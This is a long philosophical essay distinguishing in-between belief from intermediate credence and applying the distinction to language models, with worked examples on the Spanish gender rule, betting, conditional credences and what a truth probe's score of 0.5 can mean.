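# In-Between Belief and Intermediate Credence in AI Systems

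## The difference between being unsure and being divided

In-between belief and intermediate credence are two ways of falling short of plainly believing something. A traveller who cannot remember locking her front door, and thinks it about as likely as not that she did, is unsure. She has an intermediate credence, which is a middling degree of confidence. Her brother is divided. He explains at dinner with complete assurance that flying is safe, but a week later he grips the armrest on a plane as if he expects it to crash. Philosophers call a mixture like his in-between belief. The two siblings behave quite differently, although people might say that either of them only half believes the thing in question.

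Both notions come from the study of human minds. They matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers who want to know what a model takes to be true often end up with a number between 0 and 1. This number may come from the model's own statement of confidence, the probabilities it gives to words, or measurements of its internal states. A number near the middle suggests that the model is unsure, but it could also come from a model that is divided. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the model, because an unsure model would probably hedge, while a divided one would probably answer firmly but in opposite ways depending on how the question comes up.

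### Belief and credence

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. Belief in this sense doesn't require reflection, and the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include believing that one has a head and that a coffee mug is on the desk. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, and the letter p can stand for any proposition. As Jackson explains in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, one can usually be said to believe p, disbelieve it (believe its negation), or withhold belief, as a sensible person does on whether a fair coin will land heads. Philosophers who want to distinguish the coarse attitude of believing p from confidence call it outright belief.

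A credence is a degree of confidence, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0 in p is certain that p is false, and a person with a credence of 1 is certain that it is true. Someone with a credence of 0.5 regards p as just as likely to be true as false. Jackson is fairly confident that she will go to the gym later today, with a credence of about 0.8, and nearly certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, with a credence above 0.999.

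On the betting interpretation, an old account of credence, a person's credence in p is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if p is true and nothing if p is false. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays if it is open. This account has become less popular as a definition. Jackson repeats a counterexample from Eriksson and Hájek, who imagine a Zen monk with firm opinions about which mountain stands across the valley but no preferences at all, so he doesn't care what price he gets on a bet. Betting is better seen as a rough measure of credence.

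Credence and outright belief can also diverge. Suppose a woman has one ticket in a large fair lottery, and her credence that she will lose is 0.9999. Some people find it natural to say that she does not believe she will lose, since she regards the draw as an open question. Yet she may believe outright that her son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. Some philosophers conclude that the two attitudes are distinct. Others try to reduce one to the other, for instance by holding that to believe p is just to have a credence in p above some threshold. Both views assume that the subject has one credence in p and one outright attitude to it, and cases of in-between belief cast doubt on that assumption.

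### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) gives the fullest treatment of those cases in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. He models belief on character traits. To be hot-tempered is just to have certain dispositions, such as answering small provocations angrily and cooling off slowly after a quarrel. A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something under certain conditions. People have a rough picture of the dispositions that go with a hot temper, and Schwitzgebel calls such a picture a dispositional stereotype. The stereotype for believing p is the pattern of speech, action, inference and feeling that people expect of someone who believes p. To believe p is to match that pattern to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

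Schwitzgebel's running example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who has this belief has behavioural dispositions, such as tending to say so if the subject comes up and to go to the fridge when she wants a beer. She also tends to feel surprise if she finds none there, which Schwitzgebel calls a phenomenal disposition because it concerns conscious experience. And she is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, which is a cognitive disposition. Nobody could list every such disposition, and no single one is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Even a feeling of assent when the sentence runs through one's head is not sufficient, because people can feel assent to sentences they do not understand. Roughly, the more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes.

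Schwitzgebel holds that a deviation from the stereotype does not count against a belief at all if it is excused. If Joe knows there is beer in his fridge, he might still tell a thirsty guest there is none because he is stingy, or say nothing because speaking would set off a bomb or because he has blacked out. These deviations are excused. If Joe denies having beer and nobody can explain this by a lie, outside pressure or a misunderstanding of the question, his deviation is probably unexcused, and the natural conclusion is that he does not realise the beer is there.

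There is no formula for telling the two apart, but Schwitzgebel says people weigh how far the failure is likely to spread and how much it matters in the circumstances where it occurs. Stingy Joe fits the pattern again once the guest leaves, whereas the Joe who sincerely denies having beer will probably depart from it in other ways too, such as walking to the shop for some. Tumulty (2012), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, bases the contrast on whether the disposition is present at all. A friend who keeps quiet about your surprise party still has the disposition to say what she believes when you ask, but something inhibits it. In other cases the disposition is missing, and in others it is unclear whether it is missing or inhibited. For a language model, an instruction to play a part is an obvious candidate for an excuse. If a user tells a model to speak as a medieval astronomer, its answers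 give little evidence about what it would otherwise say about the planets.

Whether to ascribe a belief can depend on why anyone is asking. In Schwitzgebel's example, a child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it, but she has no clear idea whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. It seems fine to say she believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620 if the question is how she will do on a quiz about dates, but wrong if the question is what she understands of American history, since she will not conclude that any Europeans landed that year. Schwitzgebel adds that the child's state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best short description of it changes.

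In-between belief is a mix of dispositions that makes it wrong simply to say that the subject believes p and wrong simply to deny it. It is not an extra state between belief and disbelief that the subject is definitely in. Tumulty compares it to not quite managing to carry the tune of "Tea for Two". A listener can describe the singer this way without identifying another song that they are singing.

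### Ellen and Geraldine

One of Schwitzgebel's two extended examples is Ellen, a twenty-year-old who took four years of Spanish in high school. She has learned nouns such as *mesa* and *vaca*, and she sincerely agrees when told that all Spanish nouns ending in -a are feminine. But she has also come across nouns ending in -ista, such as *anarquista*, which are masculine when they refer to a man, and she uses them correctly. She would withdraw her assent to the rule if one of these words came to mind while she was considering it, but in most circumstances none does. Someone predicting which side Ellen would take in a debate about the rule can say that she believes it, but someone wondering whether she will embarrass herself speaking Spanish in Madrid should not.

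Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana, but she mostly refuses to admit this to herself. Over lunch she criticizes a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and she sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When her husband worries aloud about Adam, she defends the boy. Yet when Adam comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and suspicious, and when he denies having smoked, she doesn't believe him. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in another she would sincerely take it back.

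Schwitzgebel rejects the suggestion that Geraldine's belief simply changes with the situation, so that she believes one thing at lunch and another at two in the morning. He asks what she believes while she is hard at work on a client's account and not thinking about Adam at all. She still has both the dispositions that would show at lunch and those that would show at night, and nothing favours either set as her real belief. Someone could know everything about her dispositions and still be unable to class her as a believer or a non-believer, and Schwitzgebel holds that there is no further fact to find. A language model that nobody is querying is in something like the same position, since it has tendencies to answer one way or another but no current answer.

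Schwitzgebel rejects the idea that a number can describe what Ellen and Geraldine believe where yes or no cannot, such as a credence of 0.6 for Ellen in her rule and for Geraldine that her son is clean. A person with a credence of 0.6 is in the state that most people are in about a close election, and Ellen and Geraldine are hardly ever in that state. Each is disposed to feel quite confident in asserting one thing in some situations and the opposite in others, and a credence of 0.6 describes neither assertion.

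Schwitzgebel counts low confidence as one more way of departing from the stereotype of belief, so being unsure and being divided have something in common. At a credence of 0.75, too, saying flatly that someone believes p may be right in one context and misleading in another. But as confidence falls, the dispositions all weaken together. The person hesitates before asserting p or adds a qualification, feels less surprise if p turns out false, and does not pursue the consequences of p very far. Joe, instead of offering his guest a beer, says that he will check whether there is any. Ellen's and Geraldine's dispositions stay strong but point in different directions in different situations. Schwitzgebel finds something similar in his gradual forgetting of the telephone number of an old apartment in Berkeley. He may draw a complete blank without a prompt and be very confident with the right one,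 and a smooth decline in a single degree of confidence does not represent that. Since almost everything a language model does is a response to a prompt, this may be the closest human parallel.

The two conditions also call for different remedies. Someone who is unsure about an election has nothing to correct, and only more evidence would help. Ellen already has the evidence, and enough reflection would bring the -ista nouns to mind alongside the rule. She would then match, fairly exactly, the stereotype for believing that the rule is false.

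Some philosophers who reject this treatment think a more careful use of degrees of belief could handle such cases. Others would say that a divided subject has two contradictory beliefs. As Schwitzgebel notes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), this view comes naturally to representationalists, who hold that to believe p is to store a representation with the content p in the mind, because a mind can store both p and its negation. He answers that we can understand the claim that Geraldine believes both things only once we hear in which respects she acts like someone who believes each, and that the two beliefs add nothing to this description of her dispositions. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the stereotype account. The notion of in-between belief could survive without that account because, as Tumulty points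 out, it is available on any theory that allows a subject to meet some criteria for believing p but not others.

### From people to language models

Language models introduce a third kind of gradation, easily confused with the other two, which is the degree to which a system counts as a believer at all. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with several continuous scales, with candidates including how responsive a state is to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling it carries. A chess computer acts as though it believed that its queen is in danger, but its belief-like states are only about the game. Those of a language model cover nearly every subject that people write about and can combine to yield new conclusions, although many of them vanish at the end of a conversation and they may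 lack the emotional side of human conviction. On Shevlin's scales, one could therefore attribute beliefs to a language model in a limited way without equating it with a person or a chess program. A low position on these scales does not imply doubt about any particular proposition. A system might be a very minimal believer and still have a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France, in every setting, while Geraldine, who is clearly a believer, is divided about her son. The question of consciousness does not have to be settled first, since Schwitzgebel himself has introduced the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to a conscious side.

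A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model transforms these lists in a series of steps called layers, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. It then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z is the score. After a yes-or-no question about Spanish, for example, a model might give 0.90 to "Yes", 0.07 to "No" and the remaining 0.03 to everything else. The software picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Researchers can read the probabilities directly or estimate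 them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reads them directly for six models small enough to run locally and uses sampled estimates for three much larger ones. With either method, a token probability is initially a probability of a piece of text, and treating it as a credence in a proposition requires further argument.

A truth probe works on a model's activations, so the model does not need to answer. A researcher collects plain statements known to be true or false, runs each through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. She then fits a small classifier to separate the two groups. In a common design, the classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total s into a probe score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + exp(−s)). For a new statement,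 a score near 1 means that the activations resemble those that true statements produced, and a score of 0.5 means that they fall on the boundary between the groups. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant with three possible outputs and treats them as belief, disbelief and suspension of belief. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than anything that deserves to be called belief.

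### Two invented models

Two hypothetical language models, with invented figures, illustrate the contrast. Each model meets Ellen's proposition, that all Spanish nouns ending in -a are feminine, in two framings. A framing is a way of presenting a question or task that changes its form without adding evidence about the answer. In the first framing, someone asks the model for the rule. In the second, the model has to use the nouns, for instance by translating a sentence about an old anarchist named Pedro. The second prompt brings up a noun that is a problem for the rule, but it does not tell the model which gender the noun takes.

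| | Asked for the rule | Using the nouns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Divided model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Each figure represents the level of confidence in the rule that fits the model's behavior in that framing. The uncertain model says that the rule may or may not hold, and it wavers over the article when it writes about Pedro. The divided model states the rule without qualification, but then writes *el viejo anarquista*, using the masculine article without hesitation, as someone who thought the rule was false would. No one has told it to lie or play a role in either framing, so such instructions can't explain the mismatch.

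Betting exposes a flaw in the divided model that the uncertain model lacks. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the rule about Spanish nouns is true, and each model buys or sells it at a price that matches its credence. The uncertain model trades at 50 cents in both framings, so it loses nothing by buying in one and selling in the other. But a trader could sell the ticket to the divided model for 95 cents while it is stating rules and buy it back for 5 cents while it is translating. The divided model would then lose 90 cents whether or not the rule is true.

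A researcher who saw only the averages could not tell the two models apart, and she could be misled about how they would respond in a new framing. Suppose she tries a third framing and has each model mark a pupil's essay that states the rule. The obvious forecast for the uncertain model is 0.5 again, but this is probably the worst guess for the divided model. That model may mark the sentence correct or incorrect, and to predict which, she would have to know whether it treats marking an essay more like stating a rule or more like using the nouns.

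## Whether degrees of belief can account for in-between belief

The divided model's two figures, 0.95 when it states the rule and 0.05 when it uses the nouns, are both ordinary credences, so in-between belief might be just a credence that changes with the setting. Darrell Rowbottom, a philosopher of science, has defended this idea about people in reply to an earlier paper by Schwitzgebel. That paper, *In-Between Believing* (2001), argues that in-between states are common and that neither degrees of belief nor stored representations account for them well.

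### Konstantin, Roshini and Antonio

Schwitzgebel had no doubt about the surname of Konstantin, who lived across the hall from him in his freshman year. By eighty, Schwitzgebel will have forgotten him. In between, he will recall the surname on some occasions and not on others, and he finds it odd to suppose that the belief disappears at one particular moment. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that the belief might disappear at one moment, if the memory survives but suddenly becomes impossible to reach. He adds that even as a freshman, Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall the name when blind drunk or on a large dose of LSD. If failing to remember in some contexts were enough for in-between belief, every belief would be in-between.

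The point about drink is weaker than it looks, because Schwitzgebel counts a general shutdown of the mind as an excuse and extreme drunkenness is plausibly another, while drawing a blank at a quiet dinner is not. But Konstantin's case may reveal more about memory than about belief, as Rowbottom suspects.

Roshini, a fourth-grade teacher, always lists the low prime numbers correctly, but she usually defines a prime as a positive integer evenly divisible only by 1 and itself, a definition that includes 1. She knows that 1 is not a prime, and would correct the definition if pressed. Rowbottom sees only inconsistent beliefs here, which even brilliant people have. Credences can represent this conflict. The definition implies that 1 is prime, so her credence in the definition and her credence that 1 is not prime should add up to no more than 1. If each is 0.95, they add up to 1.9, which makes her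 incoherent even though neither credence is near the middle or has to change.

Rowbottom says that his criticisms apply equally to the examples in Schwitzgebel's next paper, which include Ellen. On this reading, Ellen is confident of her rule and also confident that *anarquista* can be masculine, but has never put the two together. This can't be true of the divided model, because its 0.05 is stipulated to be its credence in the rule itself. But a researcher who sees an actual model write *el viejo anarquista* would have to check whether it is true of that model, perhaps by asking it mid-translation whether the rule has exceptions. If the model still affirms the rule without qualification, it resembles Roshini as Rowbottom describes her.

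Rowbottom considers Antonio arguably the best of the three examples. At the birth of a child or the death of a friend, Antonio is sure that God is involved, but when the church gossip group has invaded his house, the same idea strikes him as foolish. Rowbottom objects that these are feelings, and that strength of feeling is a poor guide to strength of belief. He quotes Frank Ramsey, who helped to found the modern theory of degrees of belief: "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". Ramsey proposed looking at bets instead. But Rowbottom allows that one could revise the story so that Antonio's bets on God's existence also vary with his mood, and then the objection no longer applies. It doesn't apply to a language model either, because the evidence there consists of answers and choices.

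### Credences that depend on background information

Schwitzgebel had already rejected the suggestion that Roshini's and Antonio's degrees of belief merely go up and down. He gave the same reply that he later gave about Ellen and Geraldine, and added that Roshini and Antonio each have the opposed dispositions "at a single time". Rowbottom calls this argument flimsy, because how confident a person is in p depends on what else she takes to be true. He writes D(p, B) for her degree of belief in p given background information B. The same person can have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B1) = 1, where B1 is some other body of information. She has both credences at the same time, even though only one of them governs what she says at that time.

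In a later paper, *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom gives the example of sitting in his office, confident that nobody is outside the door. If he heard a knock, he would be confident that somebody was. Before anyone knocks, he already has both a low credence that somebody is there given no knock and a high credence that somebody is there given a knock. So Schwitzgebel's phrase "at a single time" does not exclude an account in terms of credence. Rowbottom proposes that in-between belief in p may simply be a state in which the degree of belief in p is highly sensitive to changes in context.

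As it stands, this definition covers too much. Before he hears a knock, Rowbottom plainly believes that nobody is outside his door, yet a single knock reverses that opinion, which makes it about as sensitive to context as an opinion can be. His complaint about Konstantin, that every belief would turn out to be in-between, therefore also applies to this definition. The difference between his case and Antonio's seems to be that a knock is evidence of a visitor, whereas a houseful of gossips gives Antonio no evidence about God.

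The definition can't rest on what epistemologists call resilience either. *Doxastic resilience* (Donskov, 2026) describes this as a person's disposition to change a credence when new evidence comes in. A credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads is more resilient after a thousand tosses than before the first, although the number is the same. Two unsure people can differ in resilience without either being divided.

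Rowbottom also has a counterexample to the dispositional account. Gilbert Ryle, whose work Schwitzgebel builds on, described a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin as ready to say so to himself and others, skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. Rowbottom imagines someone who skates warily, shudders and pictures disasters but never warns anyone. He is probably a prankster who is sure that the ice is thin and would enjoy seeing somebody fall through. His mixed behaviour comes from a definite belief, which Rowbottom suggests is a degree of belief together with some way of updating it.

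Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, agrees that the prankster believes, and treats his malice as an excuse. He adds that excuses must have limits, since otherwise one could defend any claim about a person's dispositions by excusing every failure. The prankster is like stingy Joe because he fits the stereotype again once the other skaters have gone, whereas Antonio's story has no equivalent of the skaters. Rowbottom raises a stronger objection when he asks how to measure the "proportion" of stereotypical dispositions a person has if nobody can say how many there are. The 2001 paper relies on this notion of proportion.

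### When the question is not before the subject

In the same essay, Schwitzgebel calls Rowbottom's position the shifting view and uses the example of Juliet to raise what he takes to be its main problem. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of class the black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good point. On the shifting view, her credence in equality is high when she is debating and lower when she is teaching. Schwitzgebel asks what her overall attitude is while she is mowing the lawn, and he thinks the view doesn't provide an answer. He also imagines her marking a black student's essay on intellectual equality. She undervalues the essay while agreeing with its conclusion, so she seems to have both attitudes at once.

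Rowbottom answers that a credence need not shift whenever the situation changes. Juliet's may stay the same while she mows, washes the dishes or sleeps, and change only when something triggers it, such as meeting a black person or imagining doing so. Ascriptions of belief have a limited range anyway, since nobody expects them to hold after severe brain damage or after the person reads a persuasive book. As for the essay, Juliet may be mistaken about her own credence, or it may fluctuate too fast for anyone to notice. Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility in her case, not that it is probable.

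This reply shows that Juliet can have a credence while she mows, but it does not explain why that credence, rather than the one she has in class, should count as her view of the races. Rowbottom comes closer to explaining this with the example of Antonio, whose credence in God might be highest when he is in a state of wonder, lower when he is calm and lowest when he is irritated. Antonio may then be a believer, an agnostic and a non-believer in turn. Rowbottom suggests that people asked about his belief would conventionally report his credence when calm. But they would then call Antonio an agnostic, and that description would be equally true of a man who was always unsure.

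The later paper distinguishes two mechanisms. In the first, a person gains information and a different conditional credence becomes active, meaning that its condition now matches her background information. Rowbottom applies this to Kaipeng, a convinced Stoic who argues that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Suppose Kaipeng's degree of belief that death is bad is 0.9 if his own death is imminent and 0.1 if it isn't. In battle he concludes that it is imminent, so the 0.9 becomes active and he trembles. Rowbottom grants that Kaipeng is not ideally rational, and the nearness of death does seem irrelevant to whether death is bad. In the second mechanism, the information stays the same, but a mood or a fear changes the value of the conditional credence. Rowbottom thinks this is the natural way to understand Antonio.

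A small change in credence can also have a noticeable effect. If a voter's confidence in a candidate is barely high enough for outright belief, a minor revelation may end that belief. But this cannot be what happens to Geraldine, because a credence that slips just below the threshold would leave her doubtful about her son, and she instead swings to the opposite opinion.

The voter example also assumes that outright belief begins at some level of credence. Ganson's *Great Expectations* argues against this with a detective story. Sherlock has 10,000 equally likely suspects: Joe the plumber, a chef and 9,998 lawyers. His credence that either Joe or some lawyer did it is 0.9999, but he can't clear the chef on that basis, because the same reasoning would clear every suspect in turn. Then he finds bloodstained plumbing tools in a place that hardly anyone but a plumber can reach, though the chef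 could have reached it more easily than the lawyers. Sherlock's credence that Joe or some lawyer did it falls to 0.9991, yet he now believes it outright and clears the chef. Ganson concludes that belief requires enough confidence to support the dispositions that go with it, but that confidence alone does not produce them. If so, a complete list of a person's credences might still leave open which propositions she relies on.

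### Tendencies and intervals

Kauss (2018), in *Credence as doxastic tendency*, reverses the usual order of explanation by starting from belief, the all-or-nothing state of holding something true, and defining a credence in p as a tendency toward believing p. This theory could easily turn a mixed profile into an intermediate credence, although it sounds close to Schwitzgebel's dispositions and so might seem to fit divided subjects better than other theories do. Suppose the strength of the tendency is the share of situations in which a person holds p true. Then if Geraldine trusts her son in half of the relevant situations, her credence that he is clean is 0.5, the same as that of a stranger who has no idea, and the divided model also gets 0.5.

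Kauss need not understand tendencies in that way. A tendency could be a pull toward belief that someone feels at a given moment. Geraldine's would then be as strong as possible at lunch and perhaps absent late at night, which is the shifting view again. Kauss also adds a second dimension, the resilience with which a person manifests the tendency, so each state gets a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. At lunch Geraldine's pair might be 1 and 0.2, since she holds it true that Adam is clean but could easily stop doing so. The pair is more informative than the 1 alone, but it leaves out what would change her mind and what state she would be in afterward. Another mother with the same pair might fall into ordinary doubt at the first bad news.

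A credence might also be imprecise, a range of values instead of a point. Rowbottom mentions this possibility in a note, and a range from 0.05 to 0.95 would at least include both of the divided model's figures. But wide ranges are suited to ignorance. Ganson borrows from Jane Friedman the case of someone who cannot judge any of a series of independent claims. She suspends judgment on each claim, on whether they are all true and on whether at least one is. If there are ten claims and her credence in each is 0.5, her credence should be about 0.001 that all are true and about 0.999 that at least one is. Someone suspending judgment would hardly have those credences. If each claim instead gets the range from 0.05 to 0.95, the range for all ten being true runs from almost 0 to about 0.60, and the range for at least one runs from about 0.40 to almost 1, so she can remain undecided about both.

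So a person with a wide range is, if anything, more hesitant than a person at 0.5. On the usual betting interpretation, someone with a range of 0.05 to 0.95 buys a $1 ticket on p only at 5 cents or less, sells only at 95 cents or more, and declines to trade at prices in between. The divided model, by contrast, will pay 95 cents in one framing and sell for 5 cents in the other. Hájek, whom Ganson quotes, classes as agnostic anyone whose set of credences includes values not close to 0 or 1. We could drop the middle of the range and keep only 0.05 and 0.95, but we would then have to specify when each applies, and the result would be a pair of Rowbottom's conditional credences.

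Someone can also expect the probability of a proposition to be extreme without being divided about it. Lennertz, in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses people who know that their evidence either strongly supports a proposition or strongly counts against it, but do not know which. For example, a patient might be holding a reliable test report in a language she can't read. It seems she could have a middling credence that she is ill, even though she doesn't think the probability given her evidence is anywhere near 50%. She is unsure but not divided, because she would hesitate wherever the question came up.

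### Prompts that add evidence and framings that do not

Rowbottom's conditional credences partly resemble a language model's tendencies to answer. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer, and these normally stay the same while people use it. The model therefore has all its tendencies at once, each conditional on a prompt. Besides background information, though, a prompt has a wording, a format and a task, any of which may affect the answer.

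Suppose a prompt quotes a reliable grammar book that lists *el anarquista* as an exception. Whether a model's credence in the rule was 0.5 or 0.95, it should now be close to 0, and it should be so in every framing. Asking for a translation instead of for the rule provides no comparable reason to change. Bayes's theorem shows how strange it would be to treat the request as evidence. For a framing F, the theorem says that

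P(p given F) / P(not-p given F) = [P(F given p) / P(F given not-p)] × [P(p) / P(not-p)].

If a model starts at 0.5, its prior odds are 1 to 1. To reach 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, it would have to treat a request for the rule as 19 times as likely if the rule is true as if it is false. To reach 0.05, it would have to treat a request for a translation as 19 times as likely if the rule is false as if it is true. But people's requests don't depend that strongly on whether a rule of Spanish grammar is true.

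A defender of the shifting view could still say that each framing adds information, because a model asked to translate now has the information that someone wants a translation. Rowbottom makes a similar point about Juliet, who presumably believes that she is looking at a black person when her bias shows. To illustrate, he also offers a subjective definition on which e is evidence for h, relative to a subject's background information b, if her degree of belief in h is higher given e and b than given b alone. By that definition, even an extra comma gives a model evidence for a claim if it raises the model's confidence in that claim. Separating evidence from framing requires an objective standard, and Rowbottom supplies one when he imagines an academic who takes his promotion to full professor as a sign that God exists, since the promotion makes the man more confident without supporting his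 conclusion.

Actual prompts often mix the two. A user who writes that her teacher taught her the rule is giving testimony, and a model may reasonably become a little more confident. The word *anarquista* is a subtler case, because it only reminds the model of something it has already learned. An ideally rational subject would not need the reminder, but Ellen does. To exclude accidental evidence, a researcher could choose the framing by coin toss and tell the model so. If its answers still moved from 0.95 to 0.05, the closest match in Rowbottom's scheme would be Antonio's change of mood, which changes his credence without giving him new information. We would need experiments to find out how far actual models move when only the framing changes.

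### A model between calls

When no prompt is running, a language model computes nothing, and its weights sit in storage. Rowbottom's conditional view gives a clear but limited account of this state. On this view, the idle divided model has a credence of 0.95 in the rule given one framing and 0.05 given the other. With no prompt to supply either framing, neither credence is active, so the model has no current credence in the rule. Juliet differs because she still has a mood and a great deal of background information while she mows her lawn.

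One might answer that the model also has background information, from training, and a resting credence given this information alone. Rowbottom points out that trying to measure a person's credence may disturb it, and compares David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions but measurement disturbs them. Every prompt would then disturb the model's resting credence. This is possible, but the weights and the prompt are enough to produce the model's answers, so explaining them doesn't require a resting credence. A neutral prompt could serve as the counterpart of Antonio's calm mood, but someone would have to decide whether stating the rule or using the nouns is the neutral task. Averaging over the two would again make the model look merely unsure.

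It's also debatable whether an inactive conditional credence is a credence at all. Kauss denies that someone literally believes p if she is merely disposed to believe it whenever the question comes up, and Rowbottom himself describes conditional credences as dispositions to have a degree of belief. By Kauss's standard, an idle model is ready to form opinions about Spanish nouns but has none. On Schwitzgebel's account, setting aside the conscious aspects of belief, the idle model's dispositions are enough to make it an in-between believer.

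### Disagreements about facts and about description

Part of the disagreement between Schwitzgebel and Rowbottom can be investigated. One question is whether Ellen would deny her rule while speaking Spanish or merely fail to apply it. Another is whether a single steady credence lies behind a mixed set of answers. If one does, as in the prankster's case, removing the reason for concealment should make the answers consistent. For a model, that reason might be an instruction to play a part.

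Juliet's essay also raises the factual question of whether opposed dispositions are present together or alternate quickly. Rowbottom thinks this is extremely hard to tell in a person, but it is easier in a language model. A researcher can stop a conversation and continue it twice from the same text, asking for the rule in one continuation and for a translation in the other. Because both start from the same text, conflicting continuations would show that the model had both tendencies at once. Rowbottom could accept that result, since he would call the tendencies conditional credences.

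Once facts like these are known, much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe them. Schwitzgebel would call the divided model in-between, and Rowbottom would say its credence is 0.95 in one setting and 0.05 in the other. Both would expect it to give the same answers and lose the same amount to a trader. Rowbottom also allows that degrees of belief may be dispositions. For Schwitzgebel, the choice of description depends partly on its purpose, as it does with the child who has read about the Pilgrims.

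The two descriptions are no longer interchangeable if a subject is divided within a single setting. Schwitzgebel thinks that a person can have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others, in many different combinations, and that this is one reason a single number is often inadequate. A model might state the rule firmly and, in the same answer, decline to draw any conclusion from it. Rowbottom would need a separate figure for each kind of response, as well as for each setting, to describe that model. These figures would amount to a list of dispositions, and he would have to show that one of them predicts the others before calling it the model's credence in the rule.

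## What a truth probe's score measures

A truth probe might provide a single measure of a model's confidence, because it works on the model's activations rather than on one type of answer. Suppose a model stores a single degree of confidence in a rule of Spanish and uses it both to state the rule and to translate. A probe that picked up this quantity would show whether the model was unsure. But researchers cannot observe a model's confidence independently, so they cannot fit a probe to it. They fit the probe to labels that mark which statements are true.

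### From activations to a score

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions with correct and incorrect answers. They gave a language model a question and one of the supplied answers, then recorded the activations at the last token as a long list of numbers, h. They labeled each list 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was incorrect.

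A linear probe adds a constant b to a weighted sum of these activations, w·h, where w is the list of weights:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

To fit the probe, a computer leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until the average loss on the labelled examples is as small as possible. The loss is −log(score) for a true statement and −log(1 − score) for a false one. A true statement has a loss of 0.11 if its score is 0.9, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. Cho and colleagues also penalize large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its examples.

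The probes' AUC on new questions ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. These results show that the activations carry a lot of information about which answers are correct. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It would be the same if all the scores were squeezed into the range from 0.49 to 0.51 without changing their order, so a high AUC is no evidence that a score of 0.5 stands for half-confidence.

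A probe's score estimates how likely the label "true" is, given the activations and the training set. If 100 training statements produce exactly the same activations and 70 of them are true, the score with the lowest average loss on those statements is 0.7. This is primarily the researcher's probability, and showing that it is also the model's credence takes a further argument. A poker player may know that she holds four aces while an opponent, after studying her face, thinks there is a 50% chance that her hand is good. That 50% describes the opponent's uncertainty.

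### Several ways to get 0.5

Suppose a probe has two weights, both equal to 3, and a constant of 0. If the two activations are 1 and −1, they contribute +3 and −3, so the total is 0 and the score is 0.5. If both activations are 0, both contributions are 0 and the score is again 0.5. This difference in contributions doesn't establish that the model is divided in the first case and uncertain in the second.

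However, the contributions depend on how the researcher describes the activations. She could instead record their sum and difference, which together contain the same information. The same probe then has a weight of 3 on the sum and 0 on the difference. For activations of 1 and −1, the sum is 0 and the difference is 2, so both contributions are now zero. Cancelling contributions are therefore a sign of conflict only if there is independent reason to think that the two activations have separate functions in the model.

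The training set matters too. By Bayes's theorem, the total s of a well-fitted probe has two parts:

s = log[P(true) / P(false)] + log[P(h given true) / P(h given false)].

The first part comes from the share of true statements in the training set and the second from the activations. If the activations are equally common among true and false statements, the second part is 0. A probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements then gives a score of 0.5. One trained on a set that is 80% true gives s = log 4, or about 1.39, and a score of 0.8, although the model and the statement are the same. For the second probe to give 0.5, the activations would have to be four times as common among false statements as among true ones, which is evidence that the statement is false.

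A probe can also give 0.5 because the input is unlike anything in its training set. When Cho and colleagues fitted a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, close to guessing. Fitting on several sets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. They also found that a simpler rule does about as well as a fitted probe. If d₁ is the distance from h to the average activations for correct answers, and d₂ is the distance to the average for incorrect ones, the rule gives a score of exp(−d₁) / [exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)]. The score is 0.5 whether both distances are 1 or both are 100, although in the second case the activations resemble neither group. Anyone applying either method to the Spanish rule would first have to check that the method works for statements about grammar.

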